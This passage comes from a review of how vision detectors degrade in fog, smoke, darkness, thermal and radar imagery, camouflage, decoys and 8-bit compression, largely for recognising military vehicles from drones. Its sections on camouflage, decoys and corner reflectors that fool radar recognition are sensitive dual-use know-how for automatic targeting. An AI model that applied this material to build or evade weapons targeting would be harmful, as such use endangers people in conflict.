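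The two studies differ on how much this training reduces accuracy in clear air. Levy Birkental and colleagues measured a loss of 5.2 points of mAP, or 9%, and 8 points, or 15%, for small drones. The July study's tracking tables for ByteTrack, one of the two tracking programs used, show hardly any loss. In 11 of the 12 combinations of four videos and three detector sizes, the detector with half-foggy training did as well in clear air as the one with clear training, or better. One possible reason is that the videos came from a different dataset than the training images, so the foggy copies may have helped by adding general variety, but four videos are too few to settle the question.

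The alternative is to clean up the image before it reaches the detector. On the same video, a dehazing network raised the score of the small detector trained on clear images from 0.27 to 0.99 at the middle fog level, but only from 0 to 0.28 at the heaviest. For detectors trained on fog, dehazing helped little and sometimes lowered the score. It also lowered the score of the largest detector without fog training, from 0 to −0.58 in the heaviest fog. A system that reports nothing scores 0, so a negative score means that the system produced false alarms or confused identities.

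These tables also contain a little evidence on model size. At the middle fog level of that video, the two larger detectors trained on clear images still scored 0.99 and 0.84, while the smallest fell to 0.27. When half the training images were foggy, the smallest scored 0.99 and the largest 0.76. Pouladi and colleagues conclude from the whole study that larger models generally cope slightly better, but that the mix of training images matters more.

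Both teams tested on fog made with the same formula, and at the same levels, as the fog in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn against this practice, so the gains are a best case. Some of the benefit probably carries over to real fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite WARLearn, a method that adapts a detector using computed fog. It scored 52.6 mAP (at an overlap of 0.50) on real foggy photographs, beating the best earlier method by 2.1%. That comparison doesn't measure how much the computed fog improved the detector itself.

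### Real smoke

Narayanan and colleagues, most of them at US Army laboratories, made real smoke instead. Military generators spread fog-oil smoke over a test range while a drone and a ground robot filmed civilian vehicles, mannequins and obstacles. Transmission through the cloud, measured with lasers, ranged from 100% to below 1%.

Four detectors trained on civilian images scored between 38 and 51 mAP on vehicles seen from the drone and between 21 and 48 from the robot, which the researchers call poor. They did not report scores for the same scenes in clear air, so readers cannot tell how much of the weakness was due to smoke and how much to unfamiliar scenes. Testing with computed fog makes it easy to separate the two effects.

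Real smoke also makes images harder to label accurately. People had trouble seeing where to draw boxes in the robot's smoky images, so the team calculated the positions from a three-dimensional map and then corrected them by hand. The smoke measurements are also approximate, because two lasers sample only two lines through an uneven cloud.

How well a dehazing method works on computed fog may be a poor guide to how well it works on smoke. FFA-Net was the second best of four methods at restoring the July study's foggy images, but on the Army's images it changed every detector's score by less than one point, both from the air and from the ground. Several methods designed for uneven haze did much better, and one raised YOLOv5's score from 42.8 to 53.4 on the drone images. The July study measured image quality and the other measured detection, but the pattern is what one would expect if uneven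 density is what makes smoke hard to remove.

*Input-Adaptive Gating of a Dehazing Front-End for On-Device Perception in Smoke-Obscured Environments* (2026) reports that an experienced firefighter looked at the system's early results and objected that synthetic haze doesn't resemble a real fire. The developers switched to images of real smoke, which left them with 165 pairs for training and 12 for testing.

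Thermal cameras avoid much of this problem in ordinary smoke. According to *SmokeSeer* (2025), smoke particles scatter visible light strongly but hardly affect the long infrared wavelengths (8 to 14 micrometres) that thermal cameras record. Hot smoke close to the fire, however, shows up in the thermal image.

However, an army can choose smoke that blocks infrared. The generators in the Army trial can also spread graphite against infrared sensors and carbon fibre against radar. The trial used only fog oil and did not include dust. Both vehicles carried thermal cameras, but the published scores are for visible images, so they don't show how well a thermal detector works in graphite smoke. Levy Birkental and colleagues mention reports that dense fog and light precipitation hampered both visual and thermal cameras during the drone sightings that closed London's Gatwick Airport.

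For a detector trained on ordinary photographs, switching to another wavelength band is a distribution shift even in clear air. Mehra (2025), in *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation*, ran models trained on visible images directly on short-wave infrared images of road scenes in measured rain and fog. An army that wants to know whether infrared helps needs to compare both bands in clear air first, or it will confuse the effect of the camera with the effect of the weather.

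### Damaged video

Motion blur can reduce detection accuracy as much as bad weather. Munir and colleagues (2024), whose results Levy Birkental and colleagues use for comparison, tested YOLOv5m on images of drones. Its mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.50 fell from 95.6 to 47.9 in simulated torrential rain and to 21.9 under heavy motion blur. A small drone that shakes in the wind or turns quickly can produce blur even in clear air.

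Compression affects some network designs much more than others. In the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small, misclassified 41.8% of clean images, slightly fewer than AlexNet's 43.5%. Under JPEG compression, SqueezeNet made 34% more errors than AlexNet. The two were within a few per cent of each other on most other kinds of damage, so a developer who tested only clean images and fog would have missed the weakness.

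A model used on video must also give steady answers from one frame to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which an image changes very slightly at each step. When the scale changed, as it does when a camera slowly approaches an object, the network ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A tracker that receives such answers may drop a target or count it twice.

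Still-image tests only roughly approximate a failing radio link. The benchmark's impulse noise, which can result from bit errors, gives scattered pixels the wrong values. Compressed digital video usually fails differently because it sends complete pictures only occasionally and just the changes in between, so one lost packet can leave a smeared block until the next complete picture. Interference on an analogue link produces snow, torn lines and loss of colour, often across the whole frame. A detector that scores well on JPEG compression and impulse noise may still fail on either kind of damaged video.

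These faults also occur together, since a drone in fog may be shaking and sending video over a weak link. *Degraded Infrared Small Object Detection via Degradation-Adapted Physics-Guided Restoration* (2026) introduces 128,000 pairs of clean and degraded infrared images. The degraded images combine fog with sensor nonuniformity, the uneven response of a thermal camera's pixels, at three strengths. This fog is also simulated, but testing combined faults can reveal interactions like the one between fog and resolution in the October study.

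## Tests on real images of night, snow, camouflage and unfamiliar equipment

Real images of the same street at noon and at midnight can't show every car in the same place. A lower score on real images can come from darkness or snow, but also from a different camera or different traffic. However, these tests use real conditions, which computed fog only imitates.

### Night and snow on the road

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime frames from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos. They tested the detectors on fog, rain, snow and night frames from ACDC, a separate driving dataset. The table gives each detector's score in clear weather and its relative drop in the other conditions. Scores are mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.50, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

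| Detector | mAP in clear weather | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (the smallest) | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector, but the averages exaggerate the loss on common objects. mAP gives each class the same weight, and the night frames contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLOv8n's average precision fell by 28% on cars, 42% on people, 88% on buses and 85% on trucks. Its mean over cars and people alone fell by 33%, compared with 58% over all classes.

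In snow, four of the five detectors also lost nothing on cars, while the losses on buses ranged from 45% to 66%. Mahin and colleagues attribute such differences to lighting and to the size and structure of the objects. Another possible explanation is that the training data contain about 140,000 cars but only 7,400 trucks and 2,700 buses. If having fewer training examples leads to larger losses, a military detector trained on few pictures of any vehicle may lose more at night than these detectors lost on cars.

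The study's clear-weather frames come from BDD100K, not ACDC, so part of each drop could come from the change of cameras and streets. The fog frames offer a rough check because they come from ACDC, like the night frames. YOLOv8n's score for cars was only 0.2% lower in fog than in the clear BDD100K frames. A large effect from the new cameras and streets would have lowered the fog score too, so the 28% loss at night is probably due to darkness.

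The overall fog result is less reliable. YOLOv8n scored 66 on buses in fog and 54 in clear air, but the fog frames contain only 23 buses. In the overall score, that rise hid a 13% loss on people. Each detector was also trained only once, so gaps of a few points between detectors may be due to chance.

At night, most of YOLOv8n's errors in detecting people were misses rather than false detections. Its recall for people fell from 45% to 25%, while its precision rose slightly, from 69% to 73%. Its confidence scores remained accurate, differing from the actual share of correct detections by an average of 1.4 percentage points at night and 1.6 in clear daylight. But people the detector misses receive no confidence score, so accurate scores do not help identify them.

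### What thermal cameras solve and what they add

A thermal camera needs no light, but it needs a difference in apparent temperature between the target and the background. A tank's steel hull heats up quickly in the sun and cools quickly after dark, while the soil around it changes more slowly. Before dawn, the hull might be at 4 °C and the ground at 9 °C, so the tank appears darker than the ground. By noon, the hull might be at 35 °C and the ground at 25 °C, so the tank appears brighter. The two temperatures cross in the morning and again in the evening, and the hull blends into the ground each time. A running engine, a hot exhaust or warm tracks may still stand out, but then the image shows a few bright patches instead of a whole tank.

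The same vehicle can therefore look very different in two thermal images, depending on the past few hours of weather and driving. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this by randomly inverting thermal images during training, so that their detector trained on vehicles both brighter and darker than the ground. Inversion can't help when a vehicle has no contrast with the ground.

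Their main experiment, also from TNO, tested how well a thermal detector works on new datasets. They trained the detector, RF-DETR, on thermal drone images from three datasets. It scored 63.3 mAP on other images from those datasets, 50.8 on a fourth dataset, Kust4K, and 25.6 on a fifth, VTUAV. Most of the training images came from drones flying at 80 to 120 metres, and Kust4K has a similar view. The VTUAV drones flew at 5 to 20 metres, so the vehicles appear larger and from a different angle.

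Some of the difference arises because VTUAV is a harder test. When Eker and colleagues added real thermal images from the new datasets to the training set, the scores rose to 67.5 on Kust4K and 52.3 on VTUAV. Without these images, the scores were 16.7 points (25%) lower on Kust4K and 26.7 points (51%) lower on VTUAV.

The cameras changed along with the flight height, and the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. Eker and colleagues also took ordinary photographs of the new scenes, converted them to greyscale and added them to the training set with their labels. These pictures contain no measurement of heat, yet they raised the score by 8.5 points on Kust4K and 8.1 on VTUAV. Roughly half of the shortfall on Kust4K and a third of that on VTUAV therefore had little to do with heat. The detector apparently lacked examples of the new scenes, viewpoints and vehicle sizes. An army that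 has ordinary drone footage of an area but no thermal footage could train a detector on it in the same way, if somebody labels the vehicles.

They also used image generators to turn the ordinary photographs into artificial thermal ones. The best mixtures of grey and generated images reached 62.4 on Kust4K and 41.6 on VTUAV, well below the scores for real thermal images. One generator lowered both scores by 4.5 points because it sometimes moved the vehicles, which left the labelled boxes in the wrong place.

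The test set probably has a smaller share of low-light images than the original datasets. The team had to align every thermal image with an ordinary photograph of the same scene, and the pairs that failed were most often taken in low light. This makes the scores a weaker guide to night use, which is one of the main reasons to carry a thermal camera.

Simulated weather is a doubtful substitute for real images. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for infrared detectors, a model scored about 77 on clean thermal images, but averaged 45 across a range of artificial corruptions and scored only 11 in artificial snow (average precision at an overlap of 0.50). The benchmark uses the same kinds of corruption that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for ordinary photographs, in which snowflakes are white. In a thermal image where white means hot, white flakes would show the snow as hot.

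### Radar from a new angle

Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that an aircraft collects along its path into an image of the ground. It depends on neither light nor heat, and it works at night and in any weather. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright reflections with a shadow, and both change with the radar's viewing direction.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents a dataset of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Drones collected the images in five kinds of scene, with the radar looking down at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° below the horizontal. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on some of these angles and tested them on the others. Networks trained on one angle were 83–89% accurate at that angle. Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when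 it was 45° away, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

A drone can easily produce a gap of 15° in flight. At a height of 300 metres, its camera points down at 30° to view a vehicle about 520 metres away along the ground, and at 45° once the drone has flown 220 metres closer.

Training on more angles did not help, at least with a fixed number of images. Shaya used 230 images of each vehicle type regardless of the number of angles. In tests at 45°, training on images taken at 30° alone gave 71.0% accuracy, while training on the same number spread over 15°, 30° and 60° gave 66.6%. Spreading them left fewer images at the angles closest to the test. Training on thousands of images at every angle might give a different result.

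A change of scene lowered accuracy even more than a change of angle. Networks trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil were right 96.8% of the time on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and trained on the background alone. Accuracy in the familiar scenes was still 75.6%, a clear sign that the background offered a shortcut. Blanking out the background, rather than the vehicles, raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%.

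That recovers 8 of the 74 points lost, so the misleading background explains only a small part of the failure. The new surroundings also alter the image of the vehicle itself. According to *ATRNet-STAR*, buildings and roadside trees can cast radar shadows over a vehicle, and echoes from nearby trees can overlap it.

Evidence on changes to the vehicle is less consistent. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports 98.4% accuracy when the configuration of two Soviet-designed vehicles changed, and 99.2% across five versions of the T-72 tank. Both results come from MSTAR, a set of military radar images from the 1990s in which the background is often enough to identify the vehicle. Shaya's network identified 73.3% of MSTAR test images correctly with the vehicle blanked out, compared with 10% for random guessing. High accuracy on a modified T-72 is therefore weak evidence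 that a network can recognize the modified tank in another location.

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, found a much larger effect when they trained on simulated radar images and tested on real ones. In earlier work, the simulated vehicles had copied the exact vehicles in the test, including their equipment, and the best method had reached 91% accuracy. The same method reached only 20% when Camus and colleagues used 3D models from the internet, with turrets pointing the wrong way, a missing fuel barrel and dimensions up to 40 centimetres off. The best of the ten methods reached 54%, and only after the team had randomly shifted the training images. The errors in the vehicle models are only part of the reason for the drop, because the new test also covered 360° of viewing directions instead of 70°. The team raised accuracy to 75% by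 varying the simulated images much more widely.

### Camouflage on military vehicles

Stein and colleagues measured how real camouflage affects a detector trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle and tested it on seven of those types: the CV90, PzH 2000, M1A2, T-90, Leopard 2, M109 and Fennek. The test set has 190 photographs of these vehicles without camouflage, 93 under foliage, 141 under netting and 69 under multispectral covers. They trained every version of the detector three times, and the table gives the mean mAP.

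| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With camouflage generated by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With camouflage generated by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With fine-tuned Qwen, 25% of training images | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
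| With fine-tuned Qwen, 50% of training images | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Camouflage cut mAP from 86.6 to 56.8, a relative drop of 34%, for the detector trained only on real photographs. Most of the difficulty is in telling the vehicle types apart. All except the Fennek, a wheeled scout car, have a barrel, turret, hull and tracks, and branches or nets hide the details that distinguish them. Multispectral covers caused a smaller loss, which Stein and colleagues attribute to the covers changing the surface but leaving more of the outline intact.

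That smaller loss is hard to interpret because the score of 75.4 covers only four types, while the 86.6 it's compared with covers seven. The smaller set may also be easier. If the detector calls a Leopard 2 a T-90, standard scoring counts both a missed Leopard 2 and a false alarm for the T-90. The multispectral set has no T-90s, so its score leaves out the false alarm.

To prepare the detector for camouflage, Stein and colleagues used two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, to add branches, nets or covers to the training photographs. People removed edited pictures with obvious faults, such as an enlarged or missing barrel. A mix of 25% edited and 75% real images worked best. With Qwen's edits, the overall score under camouflage rose by 13.1 points to 69.9, recovering 44% of the loss. The score without camouflage hardly changed.

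As a cruder alternative, the team laid black bars over 20–40% of each picture, which raised the overall score to 62.6. Since the bars look nothing like foliage, part of the benefit of generated camouflage probably comes from training on partly hidden vehicles of any kind. Training with realistic foliage helped much more, giving a score of 74.2 under real foliage compared with 58.6 for the bars.

For multispectral covers, the edited images appear not to have helped and may have done harm. The editing models had to work "zero-shot", from a written description without example pictures. The score fell from 75.4 to 70.9 with Qwen and to 66.5 with Flux. Black bars also lowered it, to 71.2. The size of these losses is uncertain because there were only 69 test pictures and results varied by several points between runs.

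The team also fine-tuned Qwen, the editing model, on real photographs of vehicles under multispectral covers. They had only 14, and no matching pictures without the covers, so they had Qwen remove the covers to create "before" images. Training images from the fine-tuned model raised the multispectral score to 76.5, or to 79.8 when they made up half the training set. At that proportion, the overall score under camouflage was five points lower than with zero-shot Qwen. An army would therefore have to decide which camouflage to train for, and its opponent could then use a different kind.

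The photographs are mostly ground-level close-ups from the web, so the study doesn't measure how much camouflage reduces the chance of finding a vehicle from the air. From a drone, a vehicle may be only 30 pixels long, and a net could hide it altogether. The team also chose the final version of each detector by its score on uncamouflaged pictures, which they list as a limitation. Teney and colleagues found with tissue images that the version that scores best on data like its training data isn't always the best one on data that differs from it.

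All the results come from one detector, GroundingDINO. It has about 170 million parameters, three times as many as the largest YOLO26 model, so the study does not show how much a small edge model's performance would drop.

### Vehicles that are not on the list

Camouflage hides a vehicle that the detector has learned to recognize. An unfamiliar vehicle causes an error even in a clear picture, because the right answer isn't among the detector's labels.

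A typical classifier can give a wrong label with high confidence because of how it calculates confidence. It gives each class a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. In an invented example with three classes, raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 become about 79%, 11% and 11%. Scores of −6, −8 and −8 produce the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. A vehicle that fits all three classes badly can therefore get a confident label if it fits one slightly better than the others. Many detectors instead score each class separately and report only scores above a threshold, so they can also miss the vehicle.

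The 15 types in the TNO photographs include the T-90 but not the T-72, the older tank it was developed from. A detector trained on these photographs would probably misidentify a T-72 as a T-90, the most similar-looking type on the list. This error could matter a good deal in Ukraine, where both armies use T-72s but T-90s are mainly Russian.

Open-set recognition is meant to solve this problem. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as two tasks, classifying examples of known classes correctly and rejecting examples of unknown ones. One method it describes measures the network's activity in the layer just before the output and rejects a new picture if that activity is too far from normal for the known classes. This should work better for a strange-looking vehicle than for one that closely resembles a known type. But a strict limit will also reject known vehicles that look unusual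 under mud or nets.

One of Shaya's radar tests comes close to open-set recognition. The networks had images of 30 vehicle types at two angles, but of the other ten at only one. At the second angle, those ten were effectively missing from the library of known vehicles. Shaya rotated the groups so that every type was missing once, and compared the results with those of networks that had no images of any type at the second angle.

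| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy when all types are missing at the second angle | Accuracy on ten missing types when the other 30 are present | Share of the missing types' images labelled as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding images of the other 30 types made the networks worse at identifying the ten missing ones. At a gap of 45°, accuracy on those ten fell from 22.4% to 9.0%. In about 98% of the errors, the networks mistook the vehicle for one of the 30 types in the library, compared with about three quarters if the errors had been random. Shaya suspects that the networks learned to treat the look of the second angle as a sign that the vehicle must be one of the 30.

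Accuracy on the 30 types at that angle was 69%, so an operator who checked only those would think the system fairly competent. Filling most of a library can therefore make its remaining gaps more dangerous. This was not a full open-set test, because the networks had seen every type from some angle and had no option to answer "unknown". A type absent from training altogether could never get the correct label.

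Shaya's proposed safeguard uses software to check whether the library has images of each candidate vehicle near the angle from which the aircraft took its image. That angle is already known, so the check needs no new network. If the library lacks those images, the aircraft's image goes to an analyst. This works for known vehicles with missing views, but it can't flag a vehicle that isn't in the library.

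Modified vehicles are harder to classify as known or unknown. A T-72 with a metal cage is still a T-72, but the cage may hide more of the tank than a net would. In Ukraine, crews have laid tyres on parked aircraft and painted stripes on trucks, and such changes can quickly make known equipment look different.

### Training on a handful of photographs

When a new vehicle appears, an army may have only a few photographs of it. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* tested a detector trained on small numbers of photographs of the same 15 vehicle types. The detector scored 62.9 mAP at an overlap of 0.50 with eight photographs per type, and 83.1 with 24. So few examples were enough for a usable score because the detector had already learned general visual features from very large image collections.

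Artificial pictures made up for much of the missing data. The team trained an image generator on the same eight photographs of each type and used it to make 150 new pictures of each. Adding these raised the score from 62.9 to 70.9. Adding 150 computer renderings of a 3D model raised it to 77.8. The best score, 82.7, came from combining the photographs and renderings with generated pictures whose outlines followed the 3D models. This nearly matched the 83.1 from 24 real photographs.

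The photographs were still essential. Renderings alone gave a score of 26.6, and generated pictures alone gave 48.8, even though the generator had learned from the same eight photographs. With 24 photographs per type, the same combination raised the score from 83.1 to 89.3, a much smaller gain than with eight.

The most effective methods require a 3D model, which may not exist for truly new equipment. An analyst could build one from photographs, but Camus and colleagues' experience with inaccurate models suggests some caution, even if small errors in shape matter more in radar images than in photographs. The test pictures were also mostly close-ups like the training pictures, so the study measured how well a detector learns to name a vehicle that is easy to find. Distance, darkness or a net would add another difference between the training and test pictures, on top of the shortage of data.

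### Decoys

"Tank" is a correct description of a picture of a good decoy, but the commander needs to know whether there is a real tank on the ground.

Suppose a hypothetical position has 20 real tanks and 30 decoys that look just like them. A detector that reports 90% of both will report 18 tanks and 27 decoys. Its recall for real tanks is 90%, but its precision is only 40%. A better detector that reports every tank-shaped object would find two more tanks and three more decoys, so its precision would still be 40%.

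Ordinary test sets can hide this failure. If annotators label pictures by looking at them, they'll label a good decoy "tank", and a detector that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct. A fair test needs labels from whoever set out the objects and separate scores for real vehicles and decoys, preferably at several distances, because a seam or a sagging barrel may be visible at 50 metres but not at 500.

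More training helps only if the images contain some difference between decoys and real equipment. An inflatable tank without a heater lacks the warm engine of a tank that has just driven, but a real tank parked all night may also be cold. Several pictures taken over time may show that an object never moves or has left no tracks. The opponent can try to imitate each of these clues, for instance with a heater or false tracks.

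Radar can be deceived too. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated placing four corner reflectors, metal shapes that send radar waves straight back, around a 2S1, a Soviet self-propelled howitzer. The researchers optimized the reflectors' positions and directions so that as one passed out of the radar's view, another took its place. In simulation, the recognition model misidentified the howitzer in 71% of test cases. The reflectors make a real vehicle look like another type, and they would cost much less than a decoy howitzer.

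## Whether small and compressed vision models lose more than large ones

The claim that small models are brittle raises two separate questions. Does a small design lose more performance than a large one when images get worse, and does compressing a network make it lose more than it did before? The answers differ, and both depend heavily on the kind of image damage.

### Five sizes of one detector

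Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested all five sizes of YOLO12, from "nano" to "extra-large", on clean and damaged versions of the COCO validation photographs. Their medium noise shifts each pixel at random, with a standard deviation of 35 to 55 grey levels out of 256. If a tank were 40 levels darker than the field behind it, that difference would be about as large as the noise.

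The table covers the versions that compute with 32-bit numbers. The scores on damaged images are calculated from the clean scores and relative drops in the study.

| Size | Clean mAP | Medium blur | Low noise | Medium noise | Relative drop, medium blur | Relative drop, medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 16.5 | 13.1% | 59.3% |
| Small | 47.6 | 41.7 | 38.8 | 25.2 | 12.4% | 47.1% |
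| Medium | 52.3 | 45.8 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 12.3% | 31.6% |
| Large | 53.5 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 37.6 | 11.6% | 29.7% |
| Extra-large | 55.1 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 40.1 | 11.9% | 27.2% |

Almost all of this study's evidence that small models are more brittle comes from its noise tests. In medium noise, the nano version lost 24 points, or 59% of its score, while the extra-large version lost 15 points, or 27%. In blur, the nano version lost a slightly larger share of its score, but the extra-large version lost more points (6.6 against 5.3). Low contrast and heavy JPEG compression lowered most versions' scores by less than 2%, regardless of size.

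Much of the gap in noise may simply reflect the lower clean scores of the smaller versions, as the accuracy line would predict. Karimov and colleagues did not test this, but their figures allow a rough check. Converted to the probit scale, the five pairs of scores lie close to a straight line:

probit(score in medium noise) ≈ 2.0 × probit(clean score) − 0.5

The line accounts for 99% of the variation (R² = 0.99) and comes within 1.5 points of every version's score. As a stricter check, we can fit the line to only the four larger versions. It then predicts about 14 mAP for the smallest, the nano version, which scored 16.5. On these figures, the nano version did no worse in noise than its clean score implies.

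On the ordinary scale, each extra point of clean mAP went with about 1.7 extra points in medium noise. In blur, the slope against clean mAP was about 0.9 on the probit scale, so an advantage on clean images carried over almost unchanged.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this line. Mean average precision isn't an accuracy, so the probit scale has no special justification here. That scale is nearly straight between 40 and 55, and a line through the unconverted scores fits almost as well (R² = 0.98). The slope also doesn't match the simple model by Miller and colleagues, in which extra noise should produce a slope below 1.

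A more serious problem is that size and clean score rise together across the five versions, so a line fitted to them cannot separate the effect of having fewer parameters from the effect of being less accurate. Separating the two would require networks of different sizes with the same clean score.

### A robot's toolbox

Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026), in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, come closer to such a comparison. They tested versions 5, 8, 9, 10 and 11 of YOLO in several sizes, on COCO and on their own photographs of 23 kinds of workshop tool. They measured robustness as the number of points a detector lost, averaged over noise, blur and changes in brightness. (The tool photographs also had changes in colour and rotation.)

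On COCO, the larger models lost fewer points, while the five YOLO versions hardly differed. This agrees with the YOLO12 results for noise. But clean scores on COCO ranged over 21 points, so the larger models also started with much higher scores.

On the pictures of tools, the best and worst models were only 2.3 points apart when the pictures were undamaged, yet the smallest models still lost the most when the pictures were damaged. The differences in clean scores can't explain much of this, so size itself may matter. Niżeniec and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had too little training data. The evidence for an effect of size is weak because the test set has only 162 pictures from one camera position, and the results for each size appear only as points on a chart.

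How the software shrinks the picture mattered far more than the choice of detector. A detector takes images of a fixed size, so the software has to reduce a larger camera frame first. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, blends only the four camera pixels nearest to each new one, while area interpolation averages all the pixels that the new one covers. If the frame is four times as wide and four times as high as the detector's input, area interpolation averages 16 pixels. Averaging 16 independent errors reduces them to about a quarter of their size, while averaging four only halves them.

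In strong noise, resizing frames with area instead of bilinear interpolation raised the average score of every YOLO version by 48 to 53 points, with YOLOv8 going from 29 to 78. The change adds no parameters to the detector. It helps only if the camera frame is larger than the detector's input, and Niżeniec and colleagues did not get this benefit on COCO, where they added the noise after resizing. Sensor noise might therefore degrade detection much less on a drone with a high-resolution camera than the YOLO12 figures suggest.

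Model size has a smaller effect in tests on real images. In the road study by Mahin and colleagues, the nano and medium versions of YOLOv8 each lost about 35 points at night. Real darkness adds noise, but it also keeps the camera from recording some objects at all, and a larger network can't recover them.

### What 8-bit numbers cost

Karimov and colleagues also converted each YOLO12 network to 8-bit numbers after training, which is the usual way to prepare a detector for a small device. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the software must set the range those values cover. It does this by calibration, running sample images through the network and recording how large the numbers in each layer become.

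Suppose the numbers in one layer run from 0 to 6 during calibration, so the 256 levels are about 0.024 apart. If a noisy image later produces a 9 in that layer, the network stores it as a 6. Calibrating on noisy images could widen the range to 9, but the levels would then be 0.035 apart, and the network would store numbers between 0 and 6 less precisely.

The next table shows the effect of the conversion with clean calibration images. Each cell gives the 32-bit figure, then the 8-bit figure.

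| Size | Clean mAP | Relative drop, low noise | Relative drop, medium noise | Relative drop, medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 / 33.3 | 24.5% / 29.4% | 59.3% / 60.6% | 13.1% / 13.2% |
| Small | 47.6 / 41.1 | 18.5% / 23.6% | 47.1% / 47.7% | 12.4% / 11.5% |
| Medium | 52.3 / 48.5 | 13.3% / 17.2% | 31.6% / 36.1% | 12.3% / 11.0% |
| Large | 53.5 / 50.8 | 12.0% / 18.4% | 29.7% / 30.0% | 11.6% / 11.7% |
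| Extra-large | 55.1 / 52.0 | 11.1% / 12.5% | 27.2% / 34.7% | 11.9% / 15.1% |

The largest drop in score comes from converting the model, before any damage to the image. The nano version lost 18% of its clean score and the large version lost 5%. These losses are much larger than the almost negligible one reported for YOLO26, so they may depend on the network design or the conversion software. Karimov and colleagues used only the default calibration method.

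Noise reduced the 8-bit version's score by a larger share than the 32-bit version's at every model size, although the difference was often small. With blur, two sizes lost a smaller share of their score after conversion to 8 bits, two lost almost the same share, and the extra-large model lost a larger one. After conversion and with medium noise, the nano model scored 13 mAP, about a third of its 32-bit score on clean images.

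The same study included a second 8-bit method, which sets the ranges while the network is running. Its scores equal the 32-bit scores to four decimal places at every size. Rounding ought to change at least the last digit, and the study contains no explanation for the match, so this is poor evidence that 8-bit conversion can leave performance intact.

Calibrating on an even mix of clean and damaged images made almost no difference in most cases, though Karimov and colleagues had hoped it would help. The extra-large version had smaller relative drops on all the damage types in their table, but partly because its clean score had fallen from 52.0 to 50.3. Its scores on damaged images, calculated from the relative drops, were the same with either calibration in low noise (45.5) and blur (44.2). They improved only in medium noise, from 34.0 to 36.2.

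### The same clean score at different sizes

The 8-bit networks also allow a comparison in noise between larger and smaller networks that have similar scores on clean images, which the five full-precision networks did not allow. Converting a larger network to 8 bits lowers its clean score to roughly that of a smaller network at 32 bits.

In two of the three comparisons between a larger 8-bit version and a smaller 32-bit version with similar scores on clean images, the larger version did better in medium noise. The 8-bit small and 32-bit nano versions scored 41.1 and 40.5 on clean images, and 21.5 and 16.5 in noise. The 8-bit medium and 32-bit small versions scored 48.5 and 47.6 on clean images, and 31.0 and 25.2 in noise. The 8-bit extra-large version had about the same clean score as the 32-bit medium version (52.0 and 52.3) but did slightly worse in noise (34.0 and 35.7).

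In two of these three pairs, the network with more parameters kept 5 to 6 points more in noise at nearly the same clean score. That fits the capacity argument better than the accuracy line. Alternatively, the conversion may mostly remove the detector's uncertain finds, which noise would have destroyed anyway. Either way, the clean score of an 8-bit network poorly predicts how it will rank against full-precision networks in noise.

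### The dispute over pruning

The debate over whether compression makes vision models brittle began with pruning. Hooker and colleagues pruned ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by gradually removing its smallest weights during training. They tested the pruned model on the ImageNet corruption benchmark and concluded that pruning makes a model much more sensitive to damaged images.

Removing 90% of the network's weights lowered its accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 72.6%. That drop alone would lead us to expect some loss on damaged images too. The last column of the table estimates that loss by assuming that accuracy on damaged images falls by the same amount as accuracy on clean images, measured on the probit scale. Hooker and colleagues did not make this estimate.

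| Damage | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, 90% pruned | Expected from the clean loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 56.2% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.8% | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 32.9% | 40.4% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 25.3% | 37.3% |

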